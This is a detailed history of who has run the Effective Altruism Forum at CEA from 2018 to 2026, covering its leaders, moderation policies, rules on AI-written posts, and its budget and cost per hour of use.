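# Who has run the Effective Altruism Forum: the staff and leaders of CEA's Online Team, 2018–2026

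## The Forum, the team behind it and its successive leaders

The Effective Altruism Forum (EA Forum, or the Forum) is a public website where people post and discuss essays, research and announcements about how to do the most good. It serves the effective altruism movement, which tries to answer that question with evidence and argument, and whose members work mostly on global poverty, animal suffering and the risks from advanced AI. The site dates from 2014, and its first posts came from a group blog that had run for the previous two years, according to the site's wiki entry, *Effective Altruism Forum*.

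The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a nonprofit, owns the Forum and employs the people who run it. Most of CEA's work is on other projects. It organises conferences, supports local and university groups, teaches online courses and makes grants. According to CEA's August 2026 job advertisement *Director of Community Growth*, its core staff grew from 42 to 66 in 2025, and the Forum has around 700,000 visitors a year.

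CEA's Online Team builds the Forum, the EA Newsletter (more than 63,000 subscribers) and the Opportunities Board, which lists jobs, fellowships and courses. In *Moving on from the EA Forum*, her farewell post as team lead, Cheng (2026) wrote that about half of the team's design and engineering capacity went to other CEA teams. She estimated that the Forum itself got a bit over 1.5 full-time equivalents (FTE) in 2026.

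The jobs are easy to confuse, partly because one person has often held two of them at once. The Online Team lead manages the staff and is responsible for every product, including the Forum and the newsletter. A Forum lead is responsible only for the site. Tremlett, who holds that job now, describes himself as "responsible for the EA Forum's success" and invites users to send him complaints and feature requests. The content lead looks after what appears on the site, a job CEA has at various times called content specialist, content manager and content strategist. Moderators enforce the conduct rules and can suspend users. Many are volunteers, and former staff tend to stay on as moderators, including JP Addison and Sarah Cheng, who both used to lead the Online Team.

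### From volunteers to CEA

Ryan Carey founded and managed the Forum and did some of the moderating. Volunteers from Rethink Charity, an effective altruism nonprofit, maintained the code, and the company Trike Apps hosted the site for free. That arrangement ended in the summer of 2017. The announcement on the Centre for Effective Altruism's blog is dated 2 July.

In *Changes to the EA Forum*, Julia Wise of CEA (2017) told users that the volunteers had decided to hand over primary responsibility for the site, but that it should run much as before. Trike Apps would continue to host it, and Rethink Charity's volunteers would continue to help with the technical side. Wise and a colleague, Larissa Hesketh-Rowe, took over as moderators from Rebecca Raible and Alison Woodman. Wise asked for more volunteers, preferably from outside CEA, and estimated the work at under an hour a week. Carey commented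 under the post that he had moved toward research and CEA had grown, so it no longer made sense for him to spend his time managing the site.

One user objected to CEA's plan to move the Forum to an address under effectivealtruism.org, the movement's introductory website, arguing that a site for newcomers shouldn't share a name with a site for long and sometimes unwelcoming arguments. A CEA staff member answered that the association already existed and that CEA didn't want to flood the Forum with beginners. Another user asked whether CEA would start forbidding posts it thought unhelpful to the movement, now that its brand was attached to the Forum. Wise replied that the existing standards would stay, and that CEA expected readers not to take everything on the Forum as CEA's view.

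In the same thread, the staff member listed some longer-term ideas, such as shared logins, but warned that developer time was short and that maintenance came before new features. Nobody at CEA was promising a new site at this point.

Addison, the engineer who took over the site, later described it more bleakly than Wise had. He remembered 300 to 400 monthly active users, faults on mobile phones, and a site so neglected that the web host was threatening to shut it off unless someone upgraded the software. He said it reached him because Carey asked CEA to take it on. The two accounts don't really conflict, since Wise was reassuring users that their discussions would carry on, while Addison was looking at the code. The state of that code probably explains why a handover that began with a promise to leave things largely alone led to a complete rebuild within about sixteen months.

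### The 2018 rebuild

Max Dalton, later CEA's executive director, oversaw the redesign. Addison did the programming. At first he didn't want to write forum software, because he thought that by 2018 somebody must already sell or give away what CEA needed.

The main candidate was Discourse, a widely used software package for online discussion. Addison thought it was fine for question-and-answer and customer support forums. But its designers had made strong choices, and nearly all of them conflicted with how people used the existing Forum. Most importantly, the interface favoured short posts that took little effort to write, while the EA Forum's readers came for long ones.

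Addison copied the software behind LessWrong, an older discussion site about human rationality and AI. LessWrong's team had written the software themselves for long posts, votes and threaded comments. Addison had been writing code for the web for only six months and later said he barely knew what he was doing. Oliver Habryka, who leads LessWrong, helped him adapt the code. Addison noted that Habryka had little incentive to help beyond caring about the result.

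The new version opened in November 2018. The EA Forum wiki entry dates the welcome post, by Aaron Gertler, to 7 November.

Building the Forum from LessWrong's code tied the two sites together for years. When CEA advertised for another engineer in 2021, it told applicants that they would also work with the LessWrong team, because the Forum was a fork of LessWrong (a copy of the code that a separate team develops independently). When Gertler left, a reader praised the warm, concise commenting guidelines beneath his farewell. He replied that they were the default text, which he thought someone at LessWrong had written before the new Forum existed. In 2026 the Online Team moved the Forum to a new codebase.

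### Who led, and when

| Person | Role | Dates | Next employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aaron Gertler | Content lead | 2018 to December 2021 | Open Philanthropy |
| Ben West | Manager of the Forum and of CEA's events | By March 2021 to April 2023 | METR, after running CEA until February 2024 |
| Lizka Vaintrob | Content lead | From 2022 | Forethought |
| JP Addison | Developer, then interim head of the Online Team | 2018 to 2023 as developer; 2023 to early 2025 as head | 80,000 Hours |
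| Sarah Cheng | Forum lead, then Online Team lead | August 2024 to July 2026 | 80,000 Hours |
| Toby Tremlett | Forum lead, in charge of moderation | From July 2026 | In post |
| Rory Fenton | Interim Online Team lead | From July 2026 | CEA's Director of Strategy |

Gertler, who had co-founded Yale's student effective altruism group and managed operations at a private foundation, was the public face of the site for the first three years. As content specialist, he edited drafts, ran events and moderated. He left on 10 December 2021 to become communications officer at Open Philanthropy, the large grantmaker now named Coefficient Giving. When a user asked whether CEA planned to replace him as the "singular and dedicated face" of the Forum, Gertler wasn't sure. He wrote that his successor might end up more focused on other CEA content, in which case he wouldn't be surprised if CEA soon hired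 a separate "head of Forum". CEA first put one person in charge of only the Forum in August 2024, when it promoted one of its own engineers.

Gertler worked under Ben West, the founder of a health technology company. West was in the job by 25 March 2021, when West (2021), in *[Job Ad] Help us make this Forum better*, wrote that Addison was the Forum's developer, that Gertler produced content and moderated, and that he himself oversaw both the Forum and CEA's Events division. The Forum was then getting over a million page views a year.

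Gertler helped choose his successor, Lizka Vaintrob. She had been on CEA's Events Team for only a few months when he invited her to apply for his job. She introduced herself to users in *Hello from the new content specialist at CEA*, and by the end of April 2022 she had published a guide to using the site. She later joined Forethought, a research organisation that studies how the world might handle the arrival of very capable AI.

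The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of effective altruism's biggest donors and best-known supporters. In the reshuffle that followed, West became head of CEA, and Addison, who had become an engineering manager two months before the collapse, took West's place as interim head of the Online Team.

CEA announced West's appointment as interim managing director on 4 April 2023. He wrote in the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Ben West appointed as Interim Managing Director* (2023) that CEA should have a director who could commit to four years or more, and that he didn't feel able to promise that. Staff betting on CEA's internal prediction market expected a permanent replacement to start in six months to a year, and it took ten months. The boards of the two charities that then housed CEA announced Zach Robinson's appointment in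 Effective Ventures' *Zach Robinson will be CEA's next CEO*. Dalton sat on the search committee.

West moved to METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, instead of returning to the Online Team. He has since left METR, whose web page *Ben West* describes him as former technical staff.

That left Addison in an interim post for about two years. He called it a hard time to take over. Vaintrob, who worked with him during that period, later wrote that talking to him helped her decide what to do in late 2022 and early 2023, when she was upset about Effective Ventures' policy on public communications.

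In August 2024 Addison stepped back from running the site day to day, and Cheng became its project lead. Addison left the staff roughly six months later, when a reorganisation reduced the Online Team to the group Cheng was already managing. He stayed on for a while as a contractor to help with basics such as the weekly email digest. His farewell post is the fullest history of the site by anyone who built it. In it he called the Forum "the work of my life" and wrote that, for the first time, he no longer felt irreplaceable there.

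Addison compared the 300 to 400 monthly users the Forum had when he started with the 3,500 it had when he left, a rise of about ten times over seven years. Cheng (2025), in *EA Forum update (June 2025)*, recalled that usage fell steadily throughout 2024, so Addison's final figure came after a year of decline from an earlier peak.

Cheng joined CEA as an engineer around late 2021. The January 2025 plan was for her to spend most of her effort on the Forum. By June she was running the whole Online Team, and she described both her role and the team as in flux while CEA aligned them with its wider strategy. She now led both the Forum and the team, with more products to look after and less staff time for the Forum.

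On 27 July 2026 Cheng announced that she had left to become a product engineer at 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. She handed the Forum and its moderators to Tremlett, and Fenton took over the Online Team on an interim basis, so the two jobs were separate again. Addison also works at 80,000 Hours, as an AI product engineer, and has been building a tool that matches people's CVs to openings on its job board.

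People left for other jobs, moved up inside CEA, or stepped back when somebody else was ready. None of these handovers looks like a sacking or a public falling-out. Of the four people who have led the team since 2021, two, Addison and Fenton, had "interim" in their titles.

### The people who stayed, and the vacancy

The Forum's engineers and designer changed less often than their managers. When Cheng left, she thanked Tremlett, the engineers Will Howard and Ollie Etherington, and the designer Agnes Stenlund for helping her run the site. Howard, Etherington and Stenlund had all worked on it for years. Etherington came from a popular chess website and had been a musician and music teacher before that. He explained the 2026 change of codebase to users. Stenlund had been a photographer before she designed software at Intercom and Basecamp.

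Tremlett studied philosophy at Warwick and did research and writing for several organisations in the movement before CEA hired him to work on content. His staff biography doesn't give a start date, but he was already directing the Forum with Cheng in the first half of 2026. The day after Cheng's announcement, he published a post introducing a page of featured posts, and he later decided to keep the page permanently. It is a little unclear from the outside how much of the site he controls. He calls himself Product Lead on the Forum, but CEA's staff page lists him as Senior Content Strategist, in charge of "the non-engineering side".

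Fenton, CEA's Director of Strategy, has described himself on the Forum as leading the Online Team. He previously ran new programmes at Innovate Animal Ag and randomised trials in Tanzania.

CEA was looking for someone to take charge of this area even before Cheng left. Early in 2026 it advertised for a *Head of Digital Product* to lead the team behind the Forum, the newsletter, the Opportunities Board and two of its courses, starting in May or sooner. The post would have reported to Jessica McCurdy, then Director of Community Growth. It was still vacant that summer. In another advertisement, *Product Lead, Opportunities Board*, which closed on 7 August, CEA wrote that it expected to hire the Head of Digital Product "later in the year".

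By August CEA was also advertising a role with McCurdy's old title but broader responsibilities. The new director would report to Robinson, run a single Community Growth Team formed by merging Events, Groups, Online and Courses, and hire and coach the leader of each part.

CEA does not appear to have named a permanent Online Team lead since Cheng left. After her departure, its *Meet the team* page listed three people under "Online": Stenlund, Etherington and Tremlett. Howard and Fenton were not on the page, though Fenton may have moved on or the page may simply have been out of date. No one listed had the title of Head of Digital Product or Director of Community Growth, but Joris Pijpers, a chief of staff, was working across the Groups, Growth and Online teams.

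## The work of the content leads and moderators

Gertler, Vaintrob and Tremlett each publicly described the content job while they held it. Their lists of tasks were almost the same. All three looked for authors, commented on drafts, wrote the newsletters, ran events and helped to moderate, but they divided their time quite differently.

In *Writing about my job*, Gertler (2021) very roughly estimated how he spent his time. He spent about a quarter of it writing and editing for other people, which covered CEA's emails and progress reports as well as users' drafts. Another quarter went to things he sent out himself, mainly the monthly EA Newsletter, the Digest (a weekly email of Forum posts) and write-ups for the Forum's writing prize. He spent a fifth on email and outside meetings, where he did technical support and asked people to write posts or take questions in an "ask me anything" (AMA)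 thread. By the time he left, he had given feedback to a few hundred people.

Gertler also took up work that users had started. When the Forum first let users create topic tags, a user called Michael opened a thread for debating them, *Propose and vote on potential tags*. Michael warned that the thread had no official mandate, and Gertler then gave it one. The site later paired the tags with the EA Wiki, so that a single page could be both a tag and a reference article.

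Vaintrob, who signs her posts Lizka, took over most of these duties and offered workshops on using the Forum. Her diary in *About my job* (Vaintrob, 2023) shows more varied work than Gertler's. In the last week of 2022 she put together the Digest, chose good posts to curate (feature), tried to get a forecasting subforum going, clarified the conduct guide, worked on a live moderation incident and wrote a brief for a possible AI safety website, in case GPT-4 brought a rush of attention. She and Addison once tried to find a job title that would tell applicants more than "Content Specialist". They considered "Forum Gardener" and other titles but gave up.

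When Tremlett joined Lizka Vaintrob in November 2023, he joked in *Hello from the new Content Manager at CEA* that he was doubling "the team formerly known as Lizka". In *Writing about my job*, Tremlett (2025) estimated that the newsletter, the Digest and curation took at most a quarter of his time. He spent much of the rest trying to meet targets, most of which he set himself. One was for 8,587 different people to log in between 1 January and 19 August 2025. To meet such targets, he emailed possible authors, searched the newsletter platform Substack for writers he wanted on the Forum, and advertised on social media. Neither Gertler nor Vaintrob mentioned a target of this kind. He also kept up older, slower work such as reading drafts. A user who runs a similar online space replied that posting had become less intimidating since Tremlett started, because he was always willing to read them.

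### Themed events

Gertler's events were mostly AMAs and the prize. Vaintrob ran larger ones. Those listed in her farewell post, *Announcing my departure from CEA (& sharing assorted notes)*, include the Criticism Contest, for critiques of effective altruism; Draft Amnesty Day, when people publish drafts they would otherwise never finish; and the 2023 Donation Election, in which users voted on where a shared fund should go. She also helped West run EA Strategy Fortnight and the AI Pause Debate, on whether to halt the development of more powerful AI systems.

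Tremlett specialises in debate weeks, when a banner on the Frontpage shows a question and readers mark on a slider how far they agree. He helped come up with both features. Events still depend on finding the right people, and Tremlett wrote that "it's crap if no one shows up". In October 2024, in *Toby Tremlett's Quick takes*, he publicly asked for people who earn money in order to give it away to answer questions during the Forum's Giving Season. When one user wondered whether CEA didn't know any, he said it did, but that a public request would reach more people.

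There isn't much evidence on which events were worth the effort. Vaintrob grew more convinced of their value over time but declined to elaborate. West commented under Cheng's farewell that a 2026 event on unawareness, the problem of acting when you haven't thought of some of the possible consequences, had made him think about his own work more than perhaps any other online event that year. He is only one enthusiastic reader, and a former manager of the team, but the events are meant to have this kind of effect.

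### From a first post to the Frontpage

Moderators review a new user's first post or comment and ban obvious spammers. They let most posts that aren't spam onto the Frontpage and send a minority to "Personal Blog", a category that doesn't appear on the Frontpage unless a reader changes the settings. Certain kinds of political post also go to Personal Blog under the EA Forum's norms. Facilitators add topic tags. After that, a post's position depends mainly on its age and votes, although curation or a mention in the Digest can bring it more readers.

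When Vaintrob arrived, a few overstretched moderators were doing nearly all of this work. She made facilitation a separate job from moderation, recruited people for both, wrote standard procedures and templates, and started a log of past incidents. She thought the split had helped with capacity, though the division of tasks between the two jobs kept changing.

The conduct rules are short. The EA Forum's guide to norms calls for writing that is kind, relevant and honest, with stricter enforcement on sensitive topics. Under *Some moderation team principles*, moderators should check their biases when somebody criticises something they like, and should be able to explain their decisions to users. The bans in the EA Forum's *Moderator Comments* are for fairly clear offences. Moderators banned one user for six months because they had strong reason to believe that four accounts voting and reacting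 on the user's post belonged to that user. They banned another for three months for rudeness after an earlier warning.

### What Vaintrob found hard

Moderation took little of Vaintrob's time but drained her. Some weeks were quiet, while in others a serious problem came up every day. At times she checked the Forum as soon as she woke and again just before she slept, even on weekends, and she could keep thinking about an open incident for days or weeks. She thought the work had probably damaged some of her friendships. During the worst stretch, the only other active moderators were West and Lorenzo Buonanno. She warned against generalising from her experience, since she knew people who seemed much less affected.

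Gertler and Vaintrob both complained about the job's scattered duties. Gertler wrote in 2021 that small, urgent problems kept pulling him away from longer and more important projects, and Vaintrob later quoted the passage, saying it rang very true. She gave the example of the newsletter, which she considered valuable and had many ideas for improving, but by the time she sat down to assemble each issue she had no time or attention left for experiments. That two people in a row reported this problem suggests it came more from a badly overloaded job than from how either of them organised their work.

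Being so visible also wore on her. Casual conversations at professional gatherings kept turning to the Forum, and she sometimes stayed away from those gatherings. She also felt she had to prove beyond doubt that her opinions about which causes matter weren't influencing her work, and she noticed that this made her flinch from inconvenient beliefs. I think that's a real drawback in someone whose job is to look after a place for open argument.

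Some people saw Vaintrob's choices, such as the wording of an announcement, the contents of a Digest or the handling of a single incident, as part of a larger CEA plan. Vaintrob answered that CEA's teams mostly made their own decisions and often disagreed with one another. The nearest thing to a coordinated plan she could remember was Giving Season in 2023, when staff on several teams had agreed to make effective giving more visible. When some users speculated that the Criticism Contest wasn't really meant to attract fundamental criticism of the movement, she replied that she did want such criticism, although she thought it was harder to do well.

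### The Community section

The longest-running suspicion of this kind concerns where posts about the movement itself appear on the Forum. Nearly every user has some interest in the movement and an opinion about it, while a technical post on pandemics may be much more useful, but to far fewer people. Votes help decide what stays on the Frontpage, so posts about the movement tend to crowd out others, even if nobody thinks they matter more. Gertler heard complaints about this before he left in 2021. In June 2022 the team gave such posts less weight for new and logged-out users, but this didn't solve the problem.

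In February, Lizka Vaintrob, Phadke and Clifford (2023) announced a month-long test in *“Community” posts have their own section, subforums are closing, and more*. Posts with the "Community" tag would move from the main list to a section further down the page, which showed three at a time, and would disappear from the feed of recent discussion. Readers could reverse both changes in their settings. Only moderators and facilitators could change the tag on a published post, because the team worried that authors would try to keep their posts out of the section.

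Many users immediately liked the change. One critic argued that people's interest in these discussions so soon after FTX collapsed showed what was on their minds, and that moving the discussions would leave some people feeling silenced.

In *Design changes & the community section (Forum update March 2023)*, Lizka Vaintrob, Stenlund and colleagues (2023) reported overwhelmingly positive feedback from at least 20 interviews and a survey with 45 responses. Engagement with Community posts had fallen by 8%, compared with 7% for the Forum as a whole. The team kept the Community section but called it a "bandaid".

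These figures are weak evidence either way. A user pointed out that a before-and-after comparison can't establish what caused a change, and Vaintrob regretted not having written down predictions. Another user asked how people could be glad to spend less time on these posts if the time spent had barely dropped. The test had also measured a milder version than the one the team now used, which collapsed the section by default so that readers had to click to see any titles.

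The argument came back in August 2025, when Arepo (2025), in *The 'community' tag is problematic*, complained that only CEA could apply or remove the tag and might be leaving it off its own posts and those of its close supporters. Arepo listed 18 recent posts and challenged readers to guess which had the tag. It was on a celebration of 10,000 giving pledges but not on a set of updates from organisations. Another user noticed that it was on an article arguing that AI safety was training too many researchers, but not on a grantmaker's post in favour of recruiting more. The AI safety researcher Kulveit, in *Jan Kulveit's Quick takes*, similarly objected that an essay on the different meanings of "charity" had received the tag although, in Kulveit's view, it was about ideas and not about people or organisations.

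Vaintrob, who had left the team by then, agreed that the boundary was fuzzy and said she often disagreed with the tags herself. But she denied that the section was a response to FTX, since the complaints and the first attempts to deal with them came earlier. Julia Wise added that in 2019 Community posts had been on a separate page. Vaintrob also remembered being so worried about suppressing useful criticism that she called West to check that they both still endorsed the plan. Arepo conceded the point about FTX but maintained that the change had in effect played down controversy.

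Her account of the motive is convincing. In 2023 the team considered leaving organisations' updates out of the section, but decided against it because that would have given them an advantage over posts criticising the same organisations. A team trying to protect CEA would have had little reason to reject that option. However, Arepo's charge was mainly about bias, and well-meaning people can still be biased. In her farewell post, Vaintrob distinguished between accusing CEA staff of secret aims and suspecting them of predictable bias, and objected only to the first.

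Users suggested giving control of the tag to independent stewards, or to a language model with published instructions. Will Aldred, a moderator, replied that the team had tried language models and found none accurate enough. The post that prompted Arepo's complaint received the tag within three hours.

### Tighter rules in 2025 and 2026

In June 2025, Cheng announced in her running thread of short notices, *Sarah Cheng's Quick takes* (2024), that moderators would start moving weak posts by new users from the Frontpage to Personal Blog. The bar for the Frontpage had been low until then. LessWrong's was much higher, and Cheng wanted the Forum to move in that direction to save readers' time.

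A user named Jason pointed out that people often criticise organisations from throwaway accounts, which look exactly like new users' accounts. Jason wanted moderators to give such posts the benefit of the doubt, and wanted somebody independent of CEA to confirm the demotion of certain critical ones. Others worried about discouraging newcomers. Cheng replied that a downvote probably discourages a new user more than a category whose name they don't recognise. She added that few posts had been moved so far, that anyone could look up which ones, and that she would restore a post if she agreed it was a mistake. She didn't take up the idea of an independent check, and noted that as head moderator she had the final say.

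*EA Forum moderator conflict of interest policy* (Cheng, 2025), published in October 2025, sets out rules that the moderators had adopted on 25 July. Moderators must tell the team about any conflict of interest, and the larger the conflict, the more reason they have to let someone else lead the case. Because CEA pays for moderation and employs some of the moderators, its employees should prefer to let an outside moderator run any case involving CEA, and the team should generally lean against moderating criticism of CEA. Cheng, the head moderator, planned to defer to outside moderators in such cases but said she could still veto any decision, so the policy relies on her restraint.

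In August 2025 the Forum also adopted LessWrong's automatic rate limits, which restrict how often people can post if they have low karma or many others have downvoted their recent contributions. Cheng's main reason was that more new users were posting a lot of poor AI-generated text. Jason objected that a small, determined group could use strong votes, which count for more than ordinary ones, to silence somebody with unpopular views. Jason proposed that a limit should require about two-thirds of the votes to be negative, and that a moderator should first review it if the user had a good record. Cheng said the team would consider this once it had data on how the limits worked.

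A limit that moderators imposed by hand in early 2026 caused more trouble. It allowed one user, a prolific critic of the view that human-level AI is close, only two comments a week, indefinitely. The critic took this as an editorial judgement about what kind of disagreement was welcome on the Forum. Tremlett said the problem was the critic's manner, citing repeated snark and long disputes that wore other people out. He recalled a week in which the critic had written almost a fifth of all the words posted on the site. Several users still thought the penalty unjustified, including one who disagreed with the critic about AI, while another user thanked the moderators. Tremlett had avoided announcing such decisions because a private message is less embarrassing. He now accepted that this had been unfair to the critic, who had to explain the restriction to everyone else.

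### AI-written posts

In February 2026, Fairless called on the Forum to adopt strong norms for disclosing AI use (*Reasoning transparency demands AI-use disclosure*, 2026). In May, *EA Forum LLM-use policy* (Tremlett and Francis, 2026) required authors to disclose AI-written text at the top of a post. Tremlett didn't want a ban, because some writers find AI very helpful and some readers don't mind it. He also didn't want to leave everything to votes, because he had seen many posts that looked substantial but contained only a couple of bullet points' worth of ideas.

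Some users objected that the first line of an essay is too important to use for a disclaimer. Owen Cotton-Barratt thought that a notice there implied something was wrong with the post. Tremlett admitted that he had partly wanted to make AI drafting slightly less attractive. Brad West, another user, argued that it matters whether someone has checked the ideas, not who typed the words. Nick Laing answered that he came to the Forum to talk to people and had a right to know when he wasn't.

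The disclosure rule lasted eight weeks. Careful authors were adding disclosures they didn't need, while others posted low-effort AI text with a note claiming they had edited it substantially. On 3 July the team replaced disclosure with automatic labels from Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, which moderators had found remarkably accurate. Comments aren't labelled, but a post can get one of three labels, ranging from "Partly AI-written" to one for text that is almost entirely AI-written. Tremlett deliberately set the thresholds so that some AI text goes unlabelled, and authors can dispute a label with the moderators.

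When Cheng left that month, she wrote that the Forum should go further and copy LessWrong's system for rejecting new users' posts outright, even though fewer people would post in the short term. She no longer trusted the community to correct itself, as the Forum's managers had when they took a hands-off approach in 2021.

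## What the Forum costs and who pays for it

### From donors to the Online Team

Most of the Forum's money has come from one donor, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which paid about 80% of CEA's running costs in 2023. That money came from its programme on global catastrophic risks, such as engineered pandemics and dangerous AI. In CEA's fundraising post late that year, West wrote that the programme tried not to pay more than its "fair share" of the costs of organisations like CEA, and that as far as he knew it had not yet settled on a share for the future.

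West expected CEA to need at least $28.2 million in 2024. If Open Philanthropy again paid 80% and other established donors gave around $2 million, CEA would still have to raise $3.6 million. To his knowledge, Open Philanthropy had never asked CEA to stop an activity because it had too little to do with catastrophic risks. But it had declined to fund some activities for that reason, and CEA could do those only if someone else paid.

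Relying on one donor is especially awkward for the Forum because people use it to criticise powerful organisations, including Open Philanthropy. West didn't know of any donor who had pressed CEA to remove a critical post, but he disliked asking an organisation to be the main funder of a site that hosts criticism of it. He wanted the Forum to have a wider range of donors.

CEA had no legal entity of its own to receive this money. It was a project of Effective Ventures (EV), a pair of charities in the UK and the US that also handled much of its administration. EV had more than ten projects when one of them, Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity, announced that it was leaving. In the announcement, Giving What We Can explained that EV was originally called the Centre for Effective Altruism and had changed its name to avoid confusion with the project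 that is still called that.

In 2023 CEA budgeted $2,157,454 for the Online Team, about 7% of its $31.4 million total, and $15.4 million for events. Another $4.7 million was for the executive office, human resources and other central costs, so the Online Team's budget doesn't include the full cost of employing its staff.

### After FTX

Much of the 2023 budget resulted from the team's earlier growth. That July, the team took questions from users in *AMA* (Lizka, 2023). Sharang Phadke, then the Forum's product manager, said there that the team had spent far less than $2 million a year before 2022, and that it had grown with the movement and with money from FTX. CEA as a whole had spent only $6.9 million in 2021.

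After the exchange collapsed, CEA spent $4.8 million to $5.8 million less in 2023 than in 2022. Job cuts accounted for hardly any of the drop. CEA had 37 core staff at the end of both years, and their pay was only about a fifth of its spending. As interim leader, West tried to avoid changes that his successor couldn't easily undo, so CEA mostly postponed hiring. Salaries are a much larger share of the Online Team's spending. Several people left the team in 2023, and CEA had no plans to replace them, although it did hire one person to work on content.

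FTX's collapse also restricted what staff could say in public, though there is little evidence about this. Under CEA's fundraising post, a user asked whether new donations might go toward EV's settlement with the FTX bankruptcy estate. The user suspected that CEA couldn't discuss it for legal reasons, and thought CEA had been too cautious about sharing information in general. CEA replied that EV had already secured the money for the settlement and wouldn't use new donations for it, but said it wouldn't comment further until the process was over. Jason, the user who later questioned the moderators' rules, thought the lawyers would probably want silence until the deadline for appeals had passed, usually 14 days after the court's order. According to the reference site Longterm Wiki, EV settled for $26.8 million, everything it had received from FTX. Vaintrob had been unhappy with EV's communications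 policy a year earlier, which suggests that the restrictions went beyond this case.

In January 2024 CEA announced that it would leave EV, set up its own legal entities and bring its operations in-house. This took much longer than planned. Two years later Zach and Oscar (2026), CEA's chief executive and chief of staff, reported that CEA was still part of EV and hoped to leave in early to mid-2026. By then the only projects left in EV were CEA and EA Funds, a group of grantmaking funds that CEA had absorbed in July 2025. A reader asked why CEA was still bothering to leave, and the reply was that EV's structure needs a chief executive in each country, while CEA's new structure would need only one in total. It is unclear from the outside whether CEA met its target.

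### Budgets and staff

The Online Team's budget was fairly close to the cost of the Forum in 2023, but the two differed considerably by 2025. People often quote the team's budget as if it were the Forum's cost.

| Period | Online Team budget | Online Team staff | Staff time on the Forum alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $2,157,454 | 10 early in the year, 8 by July | Most of it in the first half |
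| 2024 | About $1.6 million | 6 | About 5 FTE |
| Spring 2025 | About $1.3 million for the year | 5 | 3 FTE |
| June 2025 | Same budget | 6 FTE over the year | 2.5 FTE, or about $600,000 a year |
| Late 2025 | Same budget | Not stated | About 2 FTE |
| 2026 | Not stated | Not stated | A bit over 1.5 FTE |

In the 2023 question thread, Addison put the team's spending at about $2 million a year, three-quarters of it on eight full-time employees, including taxes, travel and retreats. The average salary was around $120,000. Addison had budgeted $20,000 a year for moderation, at $40 an hour for moderators and $30 for facilitators. Some of them declined payment and worked as volunteers.

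It's unclear how much of the team's time went to the Forum in those years. Addison said that the team normally put 30% to 60% of its effort into "expansionary projects", though it had concentrated on the Forum in the first half of 2023. Cheng wrote in October 2024 that the team had spent only about 10% of its staff time over the previous three years on anything other than the Forum, rising to 20% in the latest three months. These estimates conflict unless Addison was counting some large Forum projects as expansion. Cheng's estimates are consistent with her later figures, since 80% of six people is roughly the 5 FTE she gave as the starting point for the 2025 cuts.

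About $960,000 of the 2024 budget was for staff. Cheng subtracted the 10% for other projects and estimated that staff time on the Forum cost roughly $860,000 a year. The actual cost was lower because several people had chosen to take less than their full salary, but CEA still had to budget for the full amount in case they changed their minds. However, her estimate left out software subscriptions and the cost of CEA's human resources staff.

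In spring 2025 the team had five people, and CEA's *Three lower-cost options for running the EA Forum* put the time they spent on the Forum at 3 FTE. Most of the rest went to one-off jobs such as redesigning websites. By June the Forum was down to 2.5 FTE: 1 for engineering, 0.75 for content, 0.5 for running the team and 0.25 for design. In *EA Forum update (June 2025)*, Cheng estimated that this cost about $600,000 a year, plus some overhead.

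A shortage of money at CEA can't be the main reason for these cuts. Zach and Oscar reported that CEA spent $21.8 million in 2025, about the same as the year before, excluding EA Funds and an Oxford office that CEA had taken over. CEA was adding staff that year and moving the Online Team's time to other work. In *What are we doing about the EA Forum* (January 2025), Cheng had warned against cutting too far and guessed, with low confidence, that the Forum already had fewer staff than it needed to keep its value.

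### The price of an hour

Users have tried several times to judge whether the Forum is worth the money by dividing its cost by its use. The first widely discussed attempt came after CEA (2023) reported in a mid-2023 update that people had spent 133,041 hours on the site in the first half of that year.

At $2 million a year, the Forum costs $1 million for half a year, and dividing that by 133,041 hours gives about $7.50 an hour. The same user also divided the monthly cost, about $167,000, by a little over 4,000 active users, which gave about $40 each. This was much higher than the user expected. They guessed that *Dominion*, a documentary about farmed animals, had cost 10 to 100 times less per hour of attention.

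West replied that he didn't think the numbers were correct and pointed to the team's other projects. The point about other projects is fairly weak, because Addison had said that the Forum was the main focus in exactly those six months. Subtracting Cheng's 10% for other work would lower the result only to about $6.80. A bigger problem with the figure per user is that CEA counts people as active users only if they log in, which leaves out everybody who reads without an account.

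One user also objected that the team had only recently hired several developers, whose work would barely show in the 2023 figures. The person who had done the calculation agreed, and had already said that most of the value probably lay in the future. Other users discussed what an hour on the Forum was worth. They thought it had more in common with reading a specialist journal than with watching a film, because people use the Forum to critique research and look for staff or funding. West added that the same person might sensibly pay more for an hour's reading about AI safety than about animal welfare, yet pay more for a documentary about animal welfare than for one about AI.

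In June 2025 a different user redid the calculation with better information in a comment on *EA Forum update (June 2025)*. The user multiplied the team's $1.3 million budget by 2.5/6, the share of staff time that went to the Forum, and divided by 365.25 to get about $1,480 a day. People were spending around 240 hours a day on the site, so this came to $6.17 per hour of use. Cheng's rounder figure of $600,000 would give about $6.85.

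The Forum had become far cheaper to run since 2023, but the cost per hour had hardly changed because use had fallen too. The 2023 total works out at 735 hours a day, so if CEA was measuring the same thing both times, use had fallen by about two-thirds.

The user suspected that people would spend much less time on the Forum if they had to pay $6.17 an hour, and concluded that the last dollars spent on it did more harm than good. For comparison, the user estimated that one round of CEA's introductory online course cost $4.75 per hour of participation.

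Another user answered that the right measure is how much good people do because of the site, not what they would pay for it. This user valued their own work over the previous four years at $1 million or more, credited the Forum with a fifth of it, and divided the resulting $200,000 by 500 hours of reading. That gives $400 an hour, about 65 times the cost. The objection to using willingness to pay is sound, but the $400 figure is hardly evidence, because it depends on one person's guesses about the value of their own work and how much of it to credit to the Forum.

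Both figures are averages, so CEA can't tell from them whether to employ one engineer more or fewer. That depends on how many useful hours the engineer's work would add. In an example Cheng once gave, audio narration of posts was relatively quick to build and brought in very roughly 8 hours of listening a day, or 14,600 hours if it lasted five years. By comparison, her most popular post had brought in about 23 hours. At $6.17 an hour, the narration would be worth about $90,000, though some listeners would presumably have read the posts anyway.

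### Would two people have been enough?

When Addison gave the $2 million figure in the 2023 thread, a user, John Salter, called the site "a glorified subreddit" and asked why CEA couldn't have copied LessWrong and made minor changes. Phadke pointed out that CEA had done close to that for years, with one developer, Addison, doing much of the building between 2018 and 2021. Phadke also argued that the Forum was better than Reddit for long posts and serious discussion, and that most of its value came from the people who used it. Jason thought $2 million was probably too much but said the moderation was better than on any comparable part of Reddit.

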